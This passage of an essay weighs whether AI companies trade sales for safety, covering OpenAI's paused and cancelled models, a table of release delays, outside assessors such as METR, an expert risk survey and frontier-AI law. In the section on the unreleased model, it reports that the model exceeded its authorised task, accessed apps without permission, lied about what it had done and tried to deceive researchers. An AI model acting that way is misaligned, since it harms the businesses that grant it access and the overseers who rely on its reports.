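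OpenAI had paused while its rival continued, which Anthropic's revised policy warned against, but no careless company took the lead as a result. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was so high. The short pause evidently did OpenAI no serious harm, but the effect of a year's pause remains unknown.

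### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later in September. It planned to follow them in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help. Then it cancelled the launch, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done. The model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

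This is a better test of caution than the August pause because OpenAI gave up a product as well as some time. It had finished a more capable model and announced no plan to repair and release it. The tests measured misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. The 2025 framework set formal thresholds only for capabilities, so the company was apparently applying a stricter standard than it had published.

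But the same faults would have made GPT-6.1 a worse product. A business that lets a model into its email and accounts does not want it to access others without permission and then lie about it. Customers could have discovered such behaviour fairly quickly, unlike a hidden flaw in an aircraft. OpenAI may therefore have been protecting both sales and safety, which is what Askell and colleagues expect when customers can notice a danger and care about it.

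The cancellation also came at a convenient time for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and the company had recently been turning away new customers for its most expensive plan because it was short of computing power. A company in that position loses fewer sales by delaying its next model than a company whose current model is out of date.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th of that month. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's release affected OpenAI's timing, and two companies that each release a new model every few weeks will often do so close together.

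Cancelling GPT-6.1 did not keep Critical hacking ability off the market, because GPT-6 Astra already had it by OpenAI's own assessment. The public's safety therefore depends on how well Astra's safeguards work.

### How long the companies waited

| Model | Time held back | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, full version (2019) | Almost 9 months | OpenAI released it after others had published similar models |
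| LaMDA (2021) | 22 months | Google released it as Bard after ChatGPT appeared |
| Claude, first version (2022) | About a year | Anthropic released a version after rivals had narrowed the gap |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | About 2 months | Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At most 5 weeks | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Never released | OpenAI released a successor within about 2 months of the planned date |

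The delays have become much shorter since the companies began selling chatbots, as we would expect if competition limits how long a company can wait. However, development has also become faster. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September, so a five-week delay in 2026 set it back more than one in 2019 would have. The two earlier chatbot delays ended because of a rival's actions, whereas in the 2026 cases the companies said they had improved their safeguards or replaced the model.

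The 2026 decisions count as caution because both companies gave up sales or computing power to reduce a danger. They show that safety can determine which model a company releases and in which month. They also contradict the strongest version of the incentive account, in which a company cannot slow down while its rivals continue. But each delay was short enough for the company to stay among the leaders, so the decisions do not show that a company would accept falling behind.

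OpenAI's largest training run, now paused, could provide better evidence. In August the company did not say when it would resume the run. If it kept the run on hold while Anthropic or Google trained a larger model, and its records showed that it expected to lose customers, it would be accepting a serious competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. If it resumed because a rival had overtaken it, the delay would look more like Google's.

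OpenAI says that its caution has been expensive. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes safeguards at each stage, from isolated test environments to monitoring after release, and says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. The cancelled launch supports this claim. But OpenAI has an interest in telling customers, regulators and future shareholders that it can restrain itself, and it has published no estimate of the sales it lost.

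### Outside assessors

In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. It also cited its safeguards as the reason it did not need to pause. Readers with only the public version cannot easily check either claim.

In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report with better access. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a February report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the company to change the public report to match.

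Early in the year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November OpenAI invited METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards on its premises, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors are more independent than Boeing's authorised representatives, who checked designs for the FAA while working for Boeing. But the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas no law lets METR block a model, and a company that dislikes METR's findings can stop inviting it.

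### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 dangers from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. One of the dangers was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race would release unsafe systems.

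The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest on the list. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent (margin of error 12 to 21.6 per cent) if governments and companies added no new precautions. With practical precautions, they put the chance at between 5 and 10 per cent, a reduction of at least two-fifths.

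These numbers are opinions, and the definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about that much of its market value in one day in February 2023, after Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. An expert thinking about money and another thinking about deaths could have given very different estimates for the same danger.

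The experts in the study also thought that users and the general public were most vulnerable to the dangers, and that the companies and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. This matches the problem in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which a firm hurries because others would bear much of the damage.

In a safety index from the summer of 2025, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), experts gave no company a grade above D for its plans to manage extreme risks from future systems. The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, was not neutral, as it had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The grades also predate the companies' actions in 2026.

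### Laws without a gatekeeper

As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that the companies "largely set their own rules". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked Congress to adopt compulsory national requirements before its session ended.

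The federal government has a voluntary review process for new models. When it briefed companies on the process in August, the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would get access to their models, according to Axios. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, but the company still writes those promises and decides when a model is ready for release.

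The European Union regulates the most capable models more strictly. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. But companies do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission resembles an aviation regulator that can ground an aircraft but does not certify it. China comes closest to requiring approval before release, since companies must first register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Its rules mainly concern political content, and they do not bind an American company selling elsewhere.

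The companies have no common rule, but they have discussed making one. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but Siddiqui reports that agreement might be difficult. Competition law can also restrict agreements in which rivals limit what they sell. In October, OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that slowing down would require joint action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives.

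OpenAI then proposed shared limits on how far future models may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before going further. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, and that its own pause had set it back in this way. The proposal did not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would show that its safeguards worked.
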